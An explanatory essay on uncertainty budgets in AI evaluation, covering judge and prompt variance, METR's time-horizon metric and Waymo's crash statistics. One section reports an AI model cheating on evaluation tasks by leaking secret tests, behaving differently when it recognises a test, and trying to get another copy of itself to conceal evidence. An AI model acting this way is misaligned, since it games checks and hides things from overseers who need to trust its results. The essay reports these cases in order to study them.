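The judge's main effect accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the mean, and the interaction between item and judge for 16.7 per cent. Doubling the number of judges halves both terms and so removes at least 30 per cent of the variance. Doubling the number of items does not reduce the main effect, so it removes at most 28 per cent, even if it halves every other term. In Messing's projections for other designs, averaging over several judges likewise reduced the variance more than any other single change in every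 application with a judge model. The next largest reduction came from adding items for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and from adding prompts for data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on competing models' answers.

In his safety and ideology applications, the usual calculation gave standard uncertainties 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected values were about two to three times as large.

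These estimates are themselves quite uncertain. A variance estimated from three judges has two degrees of freedom, so the standard deviation is reliable only to about 50 per cent. JCGM's laboratory assigned the same number of degrees of freedom to the limits it had set by judgement on the temperature difference. Messing recommends that evaluators run a pilot study with at least 30 items, three prompts and five repetitions, or 450 calls to a model. Three prompts again give only two degrees of freedom, so the pilot can show that prompts have a large effect but cannot measure that effect precisely. The formula also treats judges as independent draws from a population of possible judges. Models trained on similar text may share a bias, which averaging would not remove.

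### A strict judge matters less in a comparison

The largest component in Messing's experiment may be harmless if the aim is only to find out which of two models is better. If a judge deducts five points from every model's score, the deduction cancels in the difference between two models, just as the tape's error cancelled in the difference between two alcoves. The judge's preference for one model over another does not cancel.

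*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) focuses on this interaction between system and judge. It criticises Messing for treating the item as the object of measurement, which answers a question about label quality, and argues that the object in a benchmark should be the system under test. Messing acknowledges that his decomposition does not capture the interaction, which could decide a close comparison.

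For large numbers of items, the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluator can detect with 95 per cent confidence approaches

1.96 · √(2σ²/J),

where σ is the standard deviation of the interaction between system and judge. If σ were 2 points, an evaluator with one judge could not resolve differences below 5.5 points, however many items the benchmark had. Four independent judges would lower this limit to 2.8 points. The paper also notes that with only one run of each combination, nobody can tell random scatter apart from a genuine three-way interaction between system, item and judge. Its own experiment therefore uses three runs.

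### Tests against an answer key and human votes

Messing checked his method on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, where the answer key makes a judge unnecessary. He used 200 questions, four phrasings of the prompt and three models. Designs chosen using his projections roughly halved the error in estimated accuracy for the same number of calls.

A table of variance shares for single answers can be quite misleading about the uncertainty of an average. The main effect of prompts was under 1 per cent of the total variance, while differences between questions, disagreements between models about particular questions, and random scatter together made up 84 per cent. But averaging over 200 questions with one prompt divides the 84 per cent by 200, leaving 0.42 per cent, and does not reduce the prompt's share. A prompt share of only half a per cent would then exceed the other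 three combined.

Messing originally included a fifth phrasing but excluded it because it did not ask for the required format, a letter. Many responses to it ran on until the software cut them off. If he had kept the phrasing and marked those responses as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70 per cent of the variance of the estimate. He also cites an earlier finding that formatting alone can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The size of the prompt component therefore depends heavily on which prompts an evaluator considers reasonable.

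Messing took 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, in which people had voted for one of two answers, and had three judge models grade them with five prompts each. He then drew samples of different sizes and calculated nominal 95 per cent intervals from a single judge and prompt. The intervals performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target value only 78 per cent of the time. Adding matches narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result from one judge with one prompt.

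Messing's intervals contained the target at least 95 per cent of the time, but the target was the average over those same three judges and five prompts, so this test could not reveal a bias that all the judges shared. The comparison with human votes is more informative. Averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the voters from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent when the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3 to 69.6 per cent when they chose between two answers. Messing also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the projected gains in precision and the gains in agreement across four categories of question, but a random ordering of four categories would give a correlation at least as high one time in six.

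Averaging over judges has not made them a substitute for people. Even at its best, the panel disagreed with the individual voter in more than a quarter of these matches, though voters also disagree with one another.

### The best of 27 attempts

An uncertainty budget assumes that the result was not chosen from several because of its value. If a developer tries several versions and publishes only the best score, luck raises that score on average. For K equally good versions, the expected gain is the standard deviation of a single score times the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 27, the gain is about 2.0 standard deviations.

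Messing chose 27 because Singh and colleagues had documented 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch. Chatbot Arena converts votes into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 56-point lead means winning 58 per cent of matches. The table gives the expected gain from reporting only the best of 27, first for the 4,676 matches and then projected to the 3,464 votes a typical model has received when it appears on the live leaderboard.

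| Method of grading | Gain on the 4,676 matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| One judge model, one prompt | 56 Elo | 41 Elo |
| Three judge models, five prompts | 32 Elo | 7 Elo |

The median model appeared in only 163 of the 4,676 matches, so even human votes left much room for luck. More votes remove most of that luck, but they help little when there is a single judge, because a developer can keep looking for a variant that the judge happens to score highly, or for a judge that scores the variant highly. Averaging over judges and prompts cuts the gain from 56 to 32 points.

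The calculation assumes that the 27 versions are equally good. Real versions differ, and the highest-scoring one may well be better than the rest, so its lead may not be entirely luck. But readers cannot calculate the correction unless developers disclose how many versions they tried. Widening the interval would not be a proper remedy, because selection biases the score upward.

### Rerunning the same tasks

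Some benchmarks report intervals but base them only on repeated runs of the same tasks. One of Messing's examples is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks for models that operate a computer by typed commands. Each model runs in a harness, the software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models in six harnesses. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard. After he allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

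The effect of the harness on individual models had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, the difference between two models tested in one harness has a standard uncertainty of 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points from this source alone, and a 95 per cent interval of almost ±10 points.

Messing recommends treating intervals from reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. Under NIST's definitions, such an interval can be valid for benchmark accuracy in one harness. But it misleads a company that wants to use the model for other tasks in its own software, which is a more common reason to look at a leaderboard. According to Messing, OpenAI similarly notes in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, that resampling only the attempts at each problem can make intervals too narrow.

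Messing also states several limits of his work. The tasks were all in English and did not include ambiguous ones that require open-ended reasoning, and he accessed the models over the internet. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, variation in that reasoning is counted in the unexplained scatter. The framework cannot determine whether a benchmark's items represent the ability its users care about. MLCommons, the organisation that publishes AILuminate, paid his salary for the work. He declares investments in several AI-related companies and has accepted a position at Google DeepMind.

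### An invented budget for 198 questions

Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on a multiple-choice benchmark with 198 questions, and the evaluator wants to estimate its generalized accuracy. The following numbers are invented.

| Source | Type | Evidence | 198 questions | 1,980 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | A | √(0.85 × 0.15/n) | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Errors in the answer key | B | Judged limits of ±2 points, divided by √3 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
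| Wording of the prompt | A | Standard deviation of the score between phrasings | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Combined standard uncertainty | | | 3.0 points | 1.7 points |

With 198 questions, the choice of questions accounts for 73 per cent of the variance, so writing more of them is sensible. Ten times as many would reduce the total uncertainty to 1.7 points, but no number of questions could reduce it below 1.5. At 1,980 questions, the evaluator would do better to check the answer key or average the score over five phrasings of the prompt than to add more questions. Averaging would lower the prompt component to 0.4 points and the total to 1.5.

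In the uncertainty component for the answer key, a single wrong key is a random event whose effect averages out over many questions, but the rate of wrong keys does not average out as long as the same people write the new questions in the same way. The best estimate of the effect of these errors may not be zero, because a wrong key usually marks a strong model's correct answers as failures and so lowers the score more often than it raises it.

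An evaluator could replace the judgement with data. Suppose experts recheck 100 of the 1,980 questions, chosen at random, and find four wrong answer keys. If the model answers questions with wrong keys correctly as often as the others but gets no credit for them, its corrected accuracy is 85/0.96 = 88.5 per cent. The estimated error rate has a standard uncertainty of about 2 points, which adds about 1.8 points to the uncertainty of the accuracy. This Type A value is larger than the 1.2 points from the judged limits of ±2 points, and the 3.5-point correction lies outside those limits.

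The prompt component would become a Type B evaluation if the evaluator copied it from a study of a different model. A Type A value, from the evaluator's own tests, can also be unreliable. With five phrasings, the standard deviation is uncertain by 36 per cent, and five phrasings by one author probably vary less than phrasings by five different users.

In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, Seryakov doubts that any general recipe exists for systematic effects in evaluations. He worked as a particle physicist at CERN, where he writes that physicists call assessing these effects "an art". He advises researchers to look for conditions that should not affect the result and vary them. If the result changes, they can add the change as another component of uncertainty or limit the conclusion to the conditions tested.

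He describes testing whether a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, played poker differently depending on its opponent's name. He ran the same hand 400 times per name. With one male and one female name, the model seemed sexist. With ten names, it seemed to react to particular names instead, playing more aggressively against Charlotte and less aggressively against Emma. When he changed the temperature, the effect moved to other names and sometimes reversed. The 400 repetitions made each result look statistically sound, but he could not learn from them which condition to vary next.

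Messing's crossed design makes part of this work routine. Once an evaluator has chosen the factors and the range of each, the design measures their effects, including interactions that varying one condition at a time would miss. The evaluator still has to make that choice, and much can depend on it. For example, including the MMLU prompt that lacks the instruction to answer with a letter would have made prompt wording the largest source of uncertainty. Excluding it is reasonable if the measurand is accuracy with properly worded prompts, but a company whose customers write their own prompts would want to know what happens when they leave that instruction out.

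## METR's time horizon: a quantity defined by its test

Hardness has no unit apart from a particular test, unlike width, which should come out the same whether measured with a tape or a laser. In the last worked example in JCGM's Guide, on the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a standard tip into a metal block five times, and the laboratory measures the average depth of the dents. The hardness index is 100 minus that depth in units of 0.002 mm, so a depth of 0.072 mm, or 36 units, gives a hardness of 64.0. Other written standards define other hardness scales.

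Two hardness-testing machines built to the same standard can make slightly different dents. National institutes therefore keep reference machines, and a laboratory corrects its result to the value the national machine would have found for the same block. It works out the correction by having both machines dent a transfer block. Nobody can repeat a reading exactly, because each new dent needs a fresh spot, and the metal there may be a little harder or softer.

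| Source | Standard uncertainty, in Rockwell units |
|---|---|
| Repeatability of the national machine and incomplete definition of hardness | 0.50 |
| Scatter of the five dents | 0.20 |
| Variation across the transfer block | 0.11 |
| Comparison of the two machines | 0.06 |
| Resolution of the display | 0.03 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 0.55 |

The first row accounts for 81 per cent of the variance, and even an unlimited number of dents would lower the total only to 0.52. Part of that row is definitional uncertainty, which remains because the written standard does not specify every detail of the test.

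METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a quantity of the same kind. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that METR would expect the model to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. Length means the time a human expert needs. The models usually work several times faster, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

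### From human hours to a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The version it released in January 2026 has 228, in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. A program can grade all of them.

To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals to attempt it under much the same conditions as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If nobody tried or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. The model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

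METR links the probability p of success to the task length t by

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. NIST's statistical model of benchmark questions uses the same kind of curve, but METR takes a task's difficulty from the human time instead of estimating it from the models' answers. METR finds the h and β that best fit the model's results, weighting each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen therefore counts four times as much as a family of one.

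Two models with the same horizon can differ a good deal on shorter and longer tasks.

| Task length | Success with h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | Success with h = 12 hours, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |
| 80 per cent time horizon | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |

The column for β = 0.6 roughly matches METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

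METR calculates the interval around h by resampling its own data. It draws task families at random, so that some appear several times and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to each sample and takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting horizons as the interval. This is a Type A evaluation, mainly of the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks.

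### Few long tasks, and fewer human times

In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

The improvement was brief because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the model's time horizon as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Locating the point where the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent requires failures as well as successes, and the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

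Thin coverage had been a problem at shorter task lengths too. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range containing the time horizons of 2025's leading models. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even unintentionally.

METR also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that about 80 per cent of individual human attempts were within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. The published intervals don't include this error, because the fit treats every task length as exact.

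Errors in the task lengths bias the horizon upward as well as adding scatter. The longest recorded times are partly those that came out too long by chance, so a model that passes those tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. To estimate the size of this effect, METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors and fitted the curve again, repeating this 200 times for each of several amounts of added noise. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon at zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

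The correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data probably already contain had no effect on the horizon in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60 per cent in the leading models' horizons.

### A better record and a shorter horizon

Until March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other choices are matters of judgement and have larger effects.

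METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there fit it badly. In the real data, those failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent later. Without them, the curve can be steeper, and the 80 per cent horizon almost doubles to more than 2 hours.

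METR tried eleven alternatives, which lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. It also tested how well each predicted results for a task family left out of the fit. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same slope for all models, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of just over 8 hours.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while those of most other models changed by 5 to 10 per cent. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of work. METR's wide intervals are justified because five tasks can change the result this much.

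METR lists these sources without combining them. They can be roughly combined in logarithms, because the errors multiply the horizon instead of adding to it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval of 5 to 66 hours corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 0.66 in the natural logarithm of the horizon. Errors in human times could reduce the horizon by zero to 60 per cent. If these figures are taken as judged limits of a rectangular distribution in the logarithm, the best correction is a reduction of 37 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of 0.26. The two components combine to √(0.66² + 0.26²) = 0.71, so the interval hardly widens. The correction matters more because it moves the estimate from 12 hours to about 7.6.

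This rough budget has no separate row for the curve because its effect overlaps with that of the human times, and treating the two as independent would count the overlap twice. After METR corrected for noise in the task lengths, the four curves for which it could calculate a horizon gave values between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

### Old models as transfer blocks

When METR enlarged its suite in January, it ran older models on the new tasks to compare results, as a hardness laboratory does with a transfer block. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. As a result, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and accepts that the quantity it estimates has also changed slightly.

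Old models cannot always be remeasured the way a stored steel block can, because developers withdraw them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed substantial changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. For the earliest models, the trend line still uses values from the old task suite.

METR replaced its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, the change of software shifted the horizons of the three models METR compared by only a few minutes. Testing the same models with both instruments can separate a change of instrument from a change in the models, provided those models are still available.

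Some errors matter less for the trend than for a single horizon. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would be unchanged. In a January post by METR (2026), one of the original work's main authors similarly argues that the long-run slope is more trustworthy than any model's exact value. He also passes on a caution from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths, so if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

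### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

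| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

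The three estimates come from the same runs but differ by a factor of more than 20. Most of that difference is definitional uncertainty. "The length of task that the model can complete" might mean the length it completes within the rules, or the length for which it can obtain a passing grade by any means. More runs would narrow the interval for either measurand but wouldn't settle which one a reader needs. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it can't use an attempt that copies the answer. For someone worried about what the model could do, the same rule may set the horizon too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

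METR looks for cheating with keyword searches and language models, and several people check the flagged runs. A cheat that this process misses counts as a success under every rule in the table, so missed cheats would remain a source of error even if everybody agreed on the definition of cheating. METR also believes that the rate of cheating depends on the exact wording of the instructions, so a different prompt could change the result again.

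METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is a day and a half of work or more than six weeks, depending on how it is defined. In a hardness test, by comparison, the incomplete definition and the national machine together contribute half a unit of uncertainty to a value of 64.

### When the system can recognise the test

A block of steel is equally hard whether or not a laboratory is testing it, but a language model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test in its instructions, such as an artificial setting or a task with an obvious automatic grader. Its test results would then not represent its behaviour in ordinary use. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but its report gives no figure for how often this occurred.

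The effect is systematic. Suppose a model breaks a certain rule in 5 per cent of ordinary cases, but recognises 60 per cent of tests and never breaks the rule in those. Evaluators will observe a rate of about 2 per cent. The standard uncertainty from scatter is 0.4 percentage points with 1,000 test runs and 0.04 points with 100,000. In both cases, the true rate lies well outside the 95 per cent interval.

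The shift is also harder to correct than a tape's error, because it may grow with the ability the evaluators want to measure. A more capable model may recognise more tests. A correction worked out for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

It can even change what a low reading means. METR found the overt misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. An engineer would normally take a lower thermometer reading to mean that the furnace has cooled, but an evaluator who sees less misbehaviour has to consider whether the model has improved or the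 test has stopped working.

Comparing the tests with records of ordinary use is one way to find out, as OpenAI did by monitoring its internal deployments. METR says an outside evaluator cannot settle the question with pre-release tests alone, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's systems.

### The dispute over what the horizon represents

Critics of the time horizon object more to the quantity itself than to its confidence intervals. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects the premise that the time a person needs measures how hard a task is for a model. METR's results give him some support. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its success evidently depends in large part on something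 other than how long a task takes a person.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times came from a small, biased sample of people. METR's testers are professionals with about five years of experience on average. METR says its human times are probably too long, because the testers come to each task without the background of someone who does such work every day. It also acknowledges that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

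An older disagreement about AI evaluation in general lies behind this one. In *Metrology for AI* (2019), Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo treated benchmarks as measuring instruments and called for the discipline that metrologists apply to theirs. On this view, the remedy for a poor time horizon estimate is more long tasks, better data on human completion times and a full uncertainty budget. Wallach and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in social science. Abilities such as reasoning are contested concepts, so evaluators have to define an ability before building a test for it. Bean and colleagues similarly argued that year for checking whether benchmarks represent the abilities they are meant to measure.

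The two positions seem compatible up to a point, judging by hardness testing. Metallurgists could standardise the Rockwell test without first agreeing on what hardness is. But a hardness number is useful beyond the test partly because, as JCGM notes, empirical equations link it to other properties for particular categories of material. The time horizon needs a similar link to real work, which reference models or narrower intervals cannot provide.

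Some evidence for such a link appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks.

| Human work required | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these points, with each group placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, which is very few, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved. The results also average over large differences between types of task, as the agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

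METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the same month. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and have no intervals. If the work week is a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times the value from OpenAI's research tasks.

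In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from OpenAI's and Google's data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. The rough doubling times of five and 3.6 months also suggest this. They don't contradict METR's main finding, though, because the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew quickly too.

METR has begun to test work that a program cannot grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises two of these tests. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The human graders in such tests are part of the measuring instrument, so their disagreements would belong in its uncertainty budget.

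The philosophers Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker propose judging an uncertainty estimate by whether it is adequate for its purpose. If every horizon is wrong by a factor of two, a forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon shifts by one doubling time, or a few months. METR's intervals are often good enough for such a forecast, but a company that needs 99 per cent reliability cannot use them. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. If 2 per cent of the tasks were impossible to pass, every model's 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

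METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because its own time horizon estimates were too uncertain.

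## Failures too rare to count: automated driving

METR would need about 300 tasks of similar length to measure 99 per cent reliability. An automated car has to be far more reliable than that. In the United States, people drive roughly 100 million miles for every death on the road, so a car could go for years without a fatal crash and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

An engineer can learn little about such events from a standard deviation. Suppose a car's distance from the middle of its lane has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the car hits a kerb if it strays 50 cm to either side. If the distribution were normal, this would happen once in 1.7 million readings. But a few thousand ordinary readings cannot confirm the distribution's shape that far out, and Bailey's survey found that such large deviations are often far more common than a normal distribution predicts. So the engineer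 has to estimate the probability of the rare event itself.

The average loss per failure can be just as misleading. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions by itself) are benign, but some are catastrophic. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 failures cause a loss of 1 unit and the other causes a loss of 10,000. The true average is 11 units, but nine out of ten samples of 100 failures will miss the large loss and give an average of 1.

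### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

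p ≈ 3/n.

A system that passes 300 trials without a failure has a failure probability of at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim of one failure in a million, it would have to pass three million trials.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by the US research organisation RAND, estimated how many miles automated cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. Google's test fleet had by then driven 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, which was too little driving to compare its injury or death rates with those of human drivers. At a rate of λ deaths per mile, the probability of driving m miles without a death is e^(−λm). Setting that probability to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of about 3/m. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence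 that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

This test is hard to pass even for a good fleet. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22 per cent for a fleet twice as safe as human drivers and 74 per cent for one ten times as safe. A single death raises the required distance to 435 million miles.

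Estimating the rate takes much longer than bounding it. A count of k independent events has a relative standard uncertainty of about 1/√k, so an estimate within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo, Alphabet's automated driving company, publishes its crash record on a page called *Waymo Safety Impact*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US cities. That is close to RAND's distance, but RAND's bound also requires that nobody died. In the previous edition, which covered 220.6 million miles, Waymo said it did not report fatal crashes separately because that was too few miles for a statistically significant result. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de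 miles* reports that this is still the case.

Less severe crashes are common enough to judge. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
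|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. But even the upper end of that interval is far below the rate for human drivers. For some kinds of crash, the record is still inconclusive. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant.

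The intervals do not cover errors in the human crash rate. Drivers do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo corrects the police figures, assuming that 32 per cent of these crashes are missing. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. This change is larger than the whole width of the statistical interval. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate an interval for the correction, which combines several sources and may differ between cities. Driving more miles does not reduce this uncertainty, as with the householder's tape.

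Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars, so the comparison may mainly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly test this objection. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent lower than for human-driven models from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

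The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's figure. The results varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles could not keep track of a large expansion, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

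For fatal crashes, Waymo has to rely on indirect evidence. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because this tests the software only on mistakes that people make, it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

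### How failure probabilities combine

A car can also be safer than any of its parts if one part takes over when another fails. Suppose two independent detection systems each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The probability that both miss is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. Showing this directly would take 300 million encounters without a joint miss, while supporting the figure for each system takes only 30,000 encounters without a miss.

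The product depends heavily on independence. Suppose 5 per cent of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as dense fog. The probability of a joint failure is then

0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² = 0.000005009,

or about 5 in a million, 500 times the earlier result. Almost all of it comes from the shared failures. They would only be as rare as the independent joint failures if their share was 0.01 per cent, and nobody could confirm so small a share without observing a great many failures.

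Ignoring correlation does much less harm in an uncertainty budget than in the risk estimate for the two detection systems. Ignoring that two alcove widths share a tape error would understate the uncertainty of their sum by 29 per cent, the most possible with two equal uncertainties. Ignoring a small dependence between the detection systems understates the risk by a factor of 500.

Failures can coincide even if the two systems have no component in common. Suppose 99 per cent of encounters are easy and neither system ever fails in them, while in the other 1 per cent each system fails independently with probability 0.01. Each still misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. But both miss with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01², which is one in a million, a hundred times the product of the two overall rates. In general, if x is the failure probability in a given encounter and both systems find the same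 encounters hard, the probability of a joint failure is

average(x²) = (average of x)² + variance of x.

The variance term is zero only if all encounters are equally hard. Two neural networks trained on similar images are probably more likely to fail in the same encounters, so engineers have to test how often both networks fail together before multiplying the two failure rates.

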